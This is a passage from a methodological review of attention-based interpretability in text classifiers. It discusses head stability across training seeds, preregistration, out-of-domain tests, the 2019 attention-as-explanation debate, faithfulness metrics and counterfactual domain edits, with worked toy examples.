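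*Explainable Authorship Verification in Social Media via Attention-based Similarity Learning* (Boenninghoff, Hessler and colleagues, 2019) reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers trained a network to decide whether the same person wrote two Amazon reviews. They ranked words by multiplying each word's weight by the weight of its sentence, then compared the rankings from one run of a five-fold cross-validation with those from the other runs, which also differed in their training data. The correlation was significant for every review (p ≤ 0.01). They describe it as high and argue that it supports attention as a sign of "linguistic importance".

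Even a weak correlation can be significant here, since for a review of average length, 282 tokens, a rank correlation of only about 0.10 would be significant at that level by the usual formula. Multiplying by the sentence weight also gives all words in a sentence a common factor, so runs with similar weights only at the sentence level will seem to have similar word weights too. For example, the network often highlighted the last sentence of a review. The two studies are also hard to compare directly, because one compared whole rankings and the other only the top words.

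More fundamentally, agreement between runs shows only that a preference is reproducible, even if it is just a preference for rare words.

With transformers, one must also decide which heads to compare, since heads are numbered arbitrarily. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four sizes of the Pythia language model. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their layer varied.

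In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to models trained with different seeds and paired each head with the one that behaved most similarly in the same layer of another model. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which is a concern for work on full-length articles. An optimiser with a different form of weight decay, which limits the size of the parameters, made heads more consistent with almost no loss in performance.

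Even 0.70 may overstate the similarity, because it is the best of several candidates and because two heads that attend mostly to the same sink will look alike. To support a claim about domains, researchers should match the heads without looking at the labels and only then calculate the match score. Picking the head most associated with the medical label in each new run would repeat the original search.

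Testing whether such classifiers usually develop some medical head requires a different method. For each training run, the researcher can search for a medical head using the discovery documents, score it on the confirmation documents, and then report how many runs succeeded. Runs that all start from the same pretrained BERT are weaker evidence for the general claim, because they inherit the same heads.

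### Preregistration

Readers usually have to trust that step 3 came before step 4. Preregistration lets them check the order, because researchers file a dated plan in a public registry before seeing the results. For an attention study, the plan would contain the reading from step 3 and the numbers of documents and shuffles.

After a borderline first result in the copying experiment, Huang committed to one larger rerun, with 500 examples per task, and to reporting the outcome whatever it was. The advantage over random heads remained, but the difference between copying and arithmetic shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 and was no longer close to significant. Without such a commitment, a researcher could have kept trying new samples until one gave a p-value below 0.05.

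Registration is less secure for computer experiments than for clinical trials, because someone can score a public dataset in a minute, register the interpretation that scored best, and then present the same result as a test. Using documents published after the registration date would prevent this. So would having people label the confirmation documents only after registration, which is possible because the classifier's weights don't depend on those labels.

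A fixed plan binds only the final test, so it need not discourage exploration, as is commonly objected. Researchers can still report anything else they notice as exploratory. But a plan can't fix a bad design. If the registered test uses a random split of the two publishers' documents, it will confirm the page header as a domain cue just as reliably as an unregistered test would.

### When a reading fails elsewhere

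If an attention head identified as medical in newspaper articles fails on clinical notes, the cause may well be that the notes are full of abbreviations the classifier has never seen. The interpretation would then still hold for newspapers. Because failure on very different text has several possible explanations, it is less informative than success, which is strong evidence for an interpretation.

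Part of a failure can come from the scoring. When Verma trained a simple classifier on some news topics and tested it on others, its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81, but the share of fake articles had also changed. Resampling to restore the original share raised F1 to 0.94, so most of the drop came from the new mix of articles and a decision threshold that no longer suited it. Average precision, which needs no threshold, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, so some of the loss was real.

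Attention studies face a similar problem because the weights in a text sum to 1, so each word tends to get less weight in a longer document. A cut-off chosen on short articles may therefore fail on long reports, even if medical words still rank highest. A rank-based score such as AUPRC, calculated within each document, needs no fixed cut-off, but it still depends on how common the labelled words are.

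Verma also tested classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of political claims, where their AUC was only 0.54 to 0.57. He considers this decisive evidence that the classifiers had not learned to judge truth. But LIAR consists of short claims rather than full articles, so the result also reflects a large change in text type.

When head 7's attention stops matching the domain labels on a new corpus, the classifier's accuracy there can help show whether the cause is unfamiliar language or a wrong interpretation of the head. If accuracy collapses too, the language may have disrupted the whole classifier, and the mismatch is little evidence against the interpretation. If the classifier still sorts the documents correctly but head 7 no longer favours medical ones, unfamiliar language is a much weaker explanation. Comparing the head with tf-idf weights on the new corpus can also show whether the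 labelled words have just become more or less common.

Sometimes an attention head behaves differently from one domain to another. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models prompts with a false statement, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then asked them to complete the same sentence. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true one when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so researchers who looked only at the average could have dismissed it. An explanation of the head based only on places would have been wrong for languages.

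Someone defending the medical interpretation of the head can therefore reasonably narrow the claim to newspaper articles. But they would be adding that restriction because the head failed on clinical notes, so the narrower claim is a new interpretation and needs to be tested on newspaper articles that were not used in the original search or the first confirmation test.

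## Whether a real match explains the classifier's decisions

Suppose head 7 has passed every test so far. Its weights favour medical documents more than shuffled labels, untrained networks or word counts can explain, and the match holds for new publishers. The head then does respond to medicine, but the classifier's decisions may still be unrelated to medicine, because none of these tests measured the classifier's output.

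### A match without dependence, and dependence without a match

Two invented classifiers show how far apart the two things can be. One sorts reviews of hospitals and restaurants into positive and negative. It has two attention heads, but its output layer uses only head 2. For "The surgeon was rude", the numbers might be:

| Word | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | Sentiment value |
|---|---|---|---|
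| The | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| surgeon | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 |
| was | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| rude | 0.05 | 0.85 | −2 |

Head 2 gives a weighted sentiment of −1.7, which a logistic function turns into a probability of 0.85 that the review is negative. Head 1 puts 3.4 times as much weight on the medical word "surgeon" as uniform attention would, and it may do so in every new collection. But replacing "surgeon" with "waiter" leaves the probability at 0.85 if head 2 treats the two words alike. Averaging the heads does not show which word the decision depends on, since "surgeon" and "rude" then both have a weight of 0.45.

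The other classifier sorts texts into medicine and law, and it gives every word the same attention weight. In "The patient was discharged", "patient" has a value of 6 towards medicine and the other words have 0, so the average is 1.5 and the probability of medicine is 0.82. Replacing "patient" with "defendant", which has a value of −6, lowers the probability to 0.18. The decision depends entirely on the domain word, but the attention ratio is 1 in both sentences.

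To tell such cases apart, a researcher has to change either the attention weights or the words and see whether the classifier's output changes. Much of the argument in 2019 was about changing the weights.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks with attention on datasets that included film reviews, news and hospital notes. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

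They also used the gradient, which estimates how much a small change to a word's input would change the output, and leave-one-out, which is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. The table gives the average rank correlation between attention and each of these measures for the two tasks with topic labels. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the words in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Each range covers the two classes.

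| Task | Gradient, recurrent network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradient, network without recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |

The gap probably arises because a recurrent network mixes information between words before the classifier computes attention, so a weight on "puck" applies to a vector that may describe the whole sentence.

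Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times, left the word vectors alone, and took the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" and gave the same output, and shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes were an exception, and moving their weights changed the output a good deal. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that reveal the diagnosis.

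The shuffling result shows that it often matters little which words receive the attention weight, but the domain may still matter a great deal. If a recurrent network has encoded a hockey article's subject in every word's vector, any weighted average of those vectors will lead to the hockey label.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, from the same year, Serrano and Smith instead removed parts of the text at the attention layer. They set the chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. One of their collections was Yahoo Answers, which has ten topics and is the source of the zebra question. In a network like that of Yang and colleagues, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted topic for 9.2% of the questions, compared with 1.8% for another sentence picked at random. The weights therefore gave some indication of importance.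 But in 89.6% of cases neither removal changed the topic, although the average question has only about six sentences.

Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough to show that a question is about sport. One would expect this of a classifier that relies on the domain, so the stable predictions are poor evidence against a domain claim.

In a stricter test, they removed items in descending order of attention until the prediction changed. They compared this with an order based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each weight. In every network that mixed information between words, the gradient order changed the prediction with fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In networks without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which agrees with the last column of the table above.

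Rescaling the remaining weights can make a removed word look influential even if its vector contains nothing about sentiment, as is the case for "surgeon". Suppose the review classifier had a single set of weights, with 0.6 on "surgeon" and 0.3 on "rude". Removing "surgeon" would raise the weight on "rude" to 0.75 and the probability of a negative review from 0.65 to 0.82. Counting only changed decisions avoids the error in this case, because the classifier still labels the review negative.

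Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and altered them separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, and that finding another does not make it false.

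Their simplest test was to train the same network with even attention weights. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for business and world news and from 0.942 to 0.934 for hockey and baseball. They dropped both news tasks, the two with topic labels, from the rest of the study because attention can hardly explain a network that performs almost as well without it. On these tasks, the network with even weights is close to the patient example, because it identifies the subject nearly as well as the original but has no attention pattern to match with anything.

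Next, they trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions with different attention, by minimising

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, and KL measures how far the new attention $\alpha_a$ is from the original $\alpha_b$. Here a single set of parameters had to work for every text. On film reviews, the copy reached an F1 of 0.906, about the same as the original, while its attention was an average distance of 0.405 from the original's, out of a maximum of 0.69. A properly trained network can therefore produce very different attention. But at the same distance in attention, the copies' predictions differed more from the original's than those in Jain and Wallace's search did. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that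 the search, which could choose new weights for each text, considerably exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate.

They also used attention weights as a fixed guide for a simpler network that processes each word separately. For diabetes, this network had an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the original network's weights and 0.503 with the weights of a copy trained to distribute its attention differently. For film reviews, the figures were 0.863, 0.905 and 0.700. The original weights are clearly not arbitrary, since they pick out words useful for the task. But as with the simple classifier that Shi and colleagues built from pooled attention, this result does not show that the original network relied on those words.

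### Single texts and pairs of texts

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) proposes that whether attention explains a model's decisions depends on the task. It compares tasks with a single text, such as sorting news, with tasks that relate two texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows accuracy and its change in percentage points under each of three ways of altering the attention weights.

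| Task | Accuracy (%) | Even weights in training and use | Even weights in use only | Shuffled weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business or world news | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Sentence pairs | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |

They argue that with a single text, a word's score depends only on that word's vector, so attention is just a gate that scales each vector. With two texts, the weights on one also depend on the other. They conclude that attention weights reflect the reasoning behind a prediction in paired-text tasks but not in single-text tasks.

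Neither half of this conclusion follows from the numbers alone. A gate that filters out irrelevant words can be part of how a classifier decides, and shuffling the weights lowered accuracy by almost eight points on Yelp. In the paired network they describe, the second sentence affects the output only through the attention weights. Holding the weights constant removes that sentence's influence, so accuracy was bound to fall to about the one in three expected from guessing, whether or not the most heavily weighted words were the reason for the answer.

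Their check with human judges has the same strengths and limits. The judges saw 100 film reviews with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and decided whether the three words with the most weight were relevant. Shuffling made these words irrelevant in 88% of the reviews, but the network still classified 84% correctly, down from 91%. The network could therefore classify reviews correctly even when the words with the most weight were irrelevant.

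Shuffling the attention weights substantially lowered accuracy in BERT, unlike in the other single-text classifiers. The argument about gates does not apply to BERT, because each token has its own query. But shuffling the weights in one layer also disrupts the vectors that later layers receive, so a fall in accuracy does not show that the most heavily weighted tokens were the reasons for a decision.

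The dispute has not ended. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, and *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) considers raw attention maps unreliable as causal explanations. One common replacement for transformers is attention rollout, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes as

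$$\tilde{A}^{L} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

$A^{(\ell)}$ holds the attention weights of layer $\ell$, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the part of each vector that skips the attention step. Rollout follows the weights through all the layers, while a raw map covers only one. It still leaves out the output layer, so in the surgeon example it would highlight "surgeon" as readily as the average of the two heads does.

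### Attention that people find convincing

A match with human labels would be at least indirect evidence about the classifier's decisions if plausible attention were usually faithful too. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, tested whether it is by training attention to follow words that people had marked. Their network judged the sentiment of one party towards another, as in "I respect my collaborator". To measure faithfulness, they masked each word separately to find the one that most influenced the prediction. They then ranked the words by attention, highest first, and counted how many came before that one.

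For correct predictions on a collection of texts about actions that help or harm someone, training on the marks reduced the count from about 8 words to 2. The attention on words ranked above the most influential one fell from 0.78 to 0.10, compared with about 0.5 for random attention.

On a collection of opinions in news text, the same training also improved accuracy, from 62.4% to 68.7%. People preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained attention in 18.0%. But when words were ranked by attention, it took about 17 to reach the most influential one, and the words above it held 0.69 of the attention, which is worse than random. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the marked phrases were too long. In a phrase like "dissatisfaction over", the network may not need "over", but training still pushed attention onto it.

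A match that researchers have trained into attention may be an unusually weak guide to decisions. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, looked at attention that nobody had trained to match human marks. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: short film-review sentences, full film reviews, sentence pairs and news articles on four topics. For each text, they averaged attention over all layers and heads, kept the 20% of tokens with the highest weights, and measured how much of the prediction survived:

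$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept}) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for its answer on the full text, $s(\text{kept})$ is the score with only the chosen tokens kept, and $s(\varnothing)$ is the score with no text. In their example, a phrase praising a film scores 0.78, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone score 0.72, and an empty input scores 0.50. The two words therefore preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the signal.

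Any two words might do as well, so Basu and Chakraborty repeated the calculation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size to give that figure a comparison. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so 46 out of 50 gives 92%. They call a rate above 60% faithful and one below 50% worse than random.

They also removed the other tokens both by deletion, which leaves a short, unnatural text, and by infill, which keeps the length by substituting tokens from other texts. In the example, infill lowers the win rate from 92% to 68%. Across the 28 combinations of model and task, switching methods moved attention's win rate across a 55% threshold five times. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. A study that used only one method could therefore have confidently reported either verdict, depending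 on which method it chose.

The news results are the closest to a test of domain claims:

| Model | Win rate with deletion (%) | Win rate with infill (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| LFM2 | 57.0 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Mistral | 51.7 | 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 49.4 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.5 | 49.4 |

Attention did clearly better than random tokens in two models, and about as well or worse in three of the others. Even GPT-2's result calls for caution, because in a separate check of different prompts, its win rate was 71.1% with a prompt that gave 47% accuracy but 58.9% with one that gave 73%.

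Topics also make the comparison difficult. In a news story about a football match, many random tokens will point to sport, so the heaviest tokens stand out less. Infill tokens taken from other articles can also indicate those articles' topics. Basu and Chakraborty filter out words that reveal the label on other tasks but acknowledge that their filter does not cover topic words. They estimate that very few such words get in, but they base this on a list of 18, which is much smaller than the vocabulary that separates sport from business.

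Attention did well elsewhere, with Qwen's win rate reaching 94.9% with deletion and 96.3% with infill on full film reviews, and about 77% with both on sentence pairs. Attention was also more reliable than gradients. With deletion, 18 of 56 results were worse than random, and 14 of those came from gradients. Gradients sometimes ranked an opening "a" above the adjectives expressing the sentiment. In a smaller test of BERT, attention beat random tokens significantly on a third of full film reviews, but on none of the texts in the four other collections.

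The sentence pairs came with words that people had marked as reasons, so Basu and Chakraborty could compare plausibility with faithfulness for each text. They used three of the seven models and measured how well the explanations agreed with the marked words by IoU. For attention, the correlation between IoU and win rate was 0.016 in GPT-2, 0.033 in DeepSeek and 0.016 in Mistral. Gradients gave similar results, and every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value.

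With about 400 texts per model, the test would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, but it could have missed a smaller one. Noise in the scores for individual texts also makes correlations look weaker. Still, if agreement with people were a good sign of faithfulness, the test should have found a correlation. The marks show how two sentences relate rather than which domain a word belongs to, so the result does not apply directly to domain labels. But anyone who treats a match with domain labels as evidence about a classifier's decisions now needs to show that the two are related.

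### Learning which heads predict the output

Averaging over all heads, as Basu and Chakraborty did, may hide useful ones. In the surgeon example, head 2 is a good guide to the decision and head 1 is useless, but the average gives them equal say. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replaced the average with a weighted sum:

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

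Here $\tau_i$ is the estimated influence of part $i$ of the input, $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention it receives from head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a coefficient for that head. To fit the coefficients, the method, AT2, removes each part with probability one half, records the model's probability of producing its original output, and repeats this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. It then picks the coefficients whose scores best predict the effects of the removals. After these 64,000 runs, AT2 can score a new text without removing any of its parts.

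The tests of AT2 used text that language models generate, such as summaries and answers to questions, and did not include classifiers. AT2 was as accurate as methods that remove parts of every new text dozens of times, even in Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging was quite inaccurate. Coefficients fitted on general instructions worked about as well as those fitted on the task itself.

The same procedure could use a classifier's probability for a label. In the surgeon example, removing "rude" would change the output and removing "surgeon" would not, so head 1 should get a coefficient near zero. A large coefficient for a head with a strong medical match would be better evidence than the match alone. It would not be conclusive, because a head can predict the effects of removing words without causing them. A third head that attended to "rude" but had no connection to the output would predict those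 effects just as well as head 2.

### Faithfulness on new domains

A head's match can hold on a new collection while its link to the output weakens. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT classifiers on one collection of reviews and tested explanations on others. One of their scores, sufficiency, measures how well a prediction survives when the classifier gets only the highest-ranked tokens. These are the results for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews:

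| Test texts | Attention | Attention × gradient | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Short film-review sentences | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Full film reviews | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

On the short sentences, attention's faithfulness score rises from 0.31 to 0.43, but the score for random tokens rises more, so attention's lead shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02. On full film reviews, the lead grows to 0.14 although attention's score barely changes. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend comparing every score with that of random tokens from the same collection.

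Multiplying each weight by its gradient gave the best results in every comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. For a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on groceries, the score for how far the prediction fell after masking the top tokens was 0.51 for attention times gradient, 0.27 for random tokens and 0.22 for attention alone. The surgeon example suggests that multiplying by the gradient helps because it discounts weights that don't affect the output. The output does not respond to head 1, so the gradient for its weight on "surgeon" is zero, and so is the product, however large the weight.

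They also tested classifiers that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. In 9 of 12 transfers to a new collection, one such design was not significantly worse than a network that used the full text, though with five runs each the comparison could miss moderate differences. In this design, the classification step cannot use the omitted words directly. But the part that selects the words processes the whole text, so its selection can still carry information about the omitted words.

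### Replacing the domain words

Removing words tests whether a classifier needs them, but it removes everything they contribute, not only their domain. Testing a claim about medicine requires a narrower change that replaces the medical content and keeps the evidence for the class. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes edits that move a sentence to another domain while changing it as little as possible. *ReMask* (2023) treats a text as a combination of a domain $\mathcal{D}$ and content $X$ that does not depend on the domain. To replace $\mathcal{D}$ and keep $X$, it masks the words specific to the old domain, then has a language model rewrite the masked text for the new one.

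For a classifier with two classes, the effect on the output can be measured as

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\ell(x_i') - \ell(x_i)\right|$$

where $x_i'$ is the edited version of text $x_i$ and $\ell$ is the log-odds of one class. In the surgeon example, replacing "surgeon" with "waiter" gives a change of 0. In the patient example, replacing "patient" with "defendant" moves the log-odds from 1.5 to −1.5, a change of 3. The measure gets both cases right, although the attention weights pointed the wrong way in each.

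The difficulty is keeping the class evidence intact. *DoCoGen* (2022) includes an airline complaint that its system rewrote as a complaint about kitchen goods. In the original, a strike delays the writer's flight for over four hours and nobody sends a notification, while in the new version a strike leaves the writer without a coffee maker for the night. Both are negative, but one is perhaps more negative than the other, and a sentiment classifier could respond to that difference rather than to the domain. People who do not know which version is the original should therefore rate both, and the test should use only pairs with similar ratings.

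Replacing a word with another from the same domain provides a baseline. If changing "surgeon" to "dentist" affects the output as much as changing it to "waiter", the classifier is responding to the specific word rather than its medical domain. Changing "rude" to "kind" checks that the output can change at all. The replacement words should be about as common as the originals, or their rarity could explain the result.

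A topic classifier needs a different design, because the domain words are the evidence for the class. The test has to keep the words behind the rival explanation fixed. In the news articles that Shi and colleagues studied, a researcher could replace the business vocabulary with sports vocabulary and leave the publisher's words, "boston" and "massachusetts", in place. If the label changes to sport, the subject vocabulary has more influence than the publisher's words. If it stays at business, the publisher's words probably account for much of the decision.

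A large change still does not show that the matching head is responsible, because domain information can reach the output by other routes. To test head 7, a researcher can run the original text through the classifier but replace head 7's output with the output it produced on the edited text. If the full edit changes the log-odds by 3 and the replacement changes them by 2.5, most of the effect can pass through head 7. If the replacement changes them by only 0.1, the classifier depends on the domain, but head 7 on its own contributes little to that dependence, however closely its weights match the labels.
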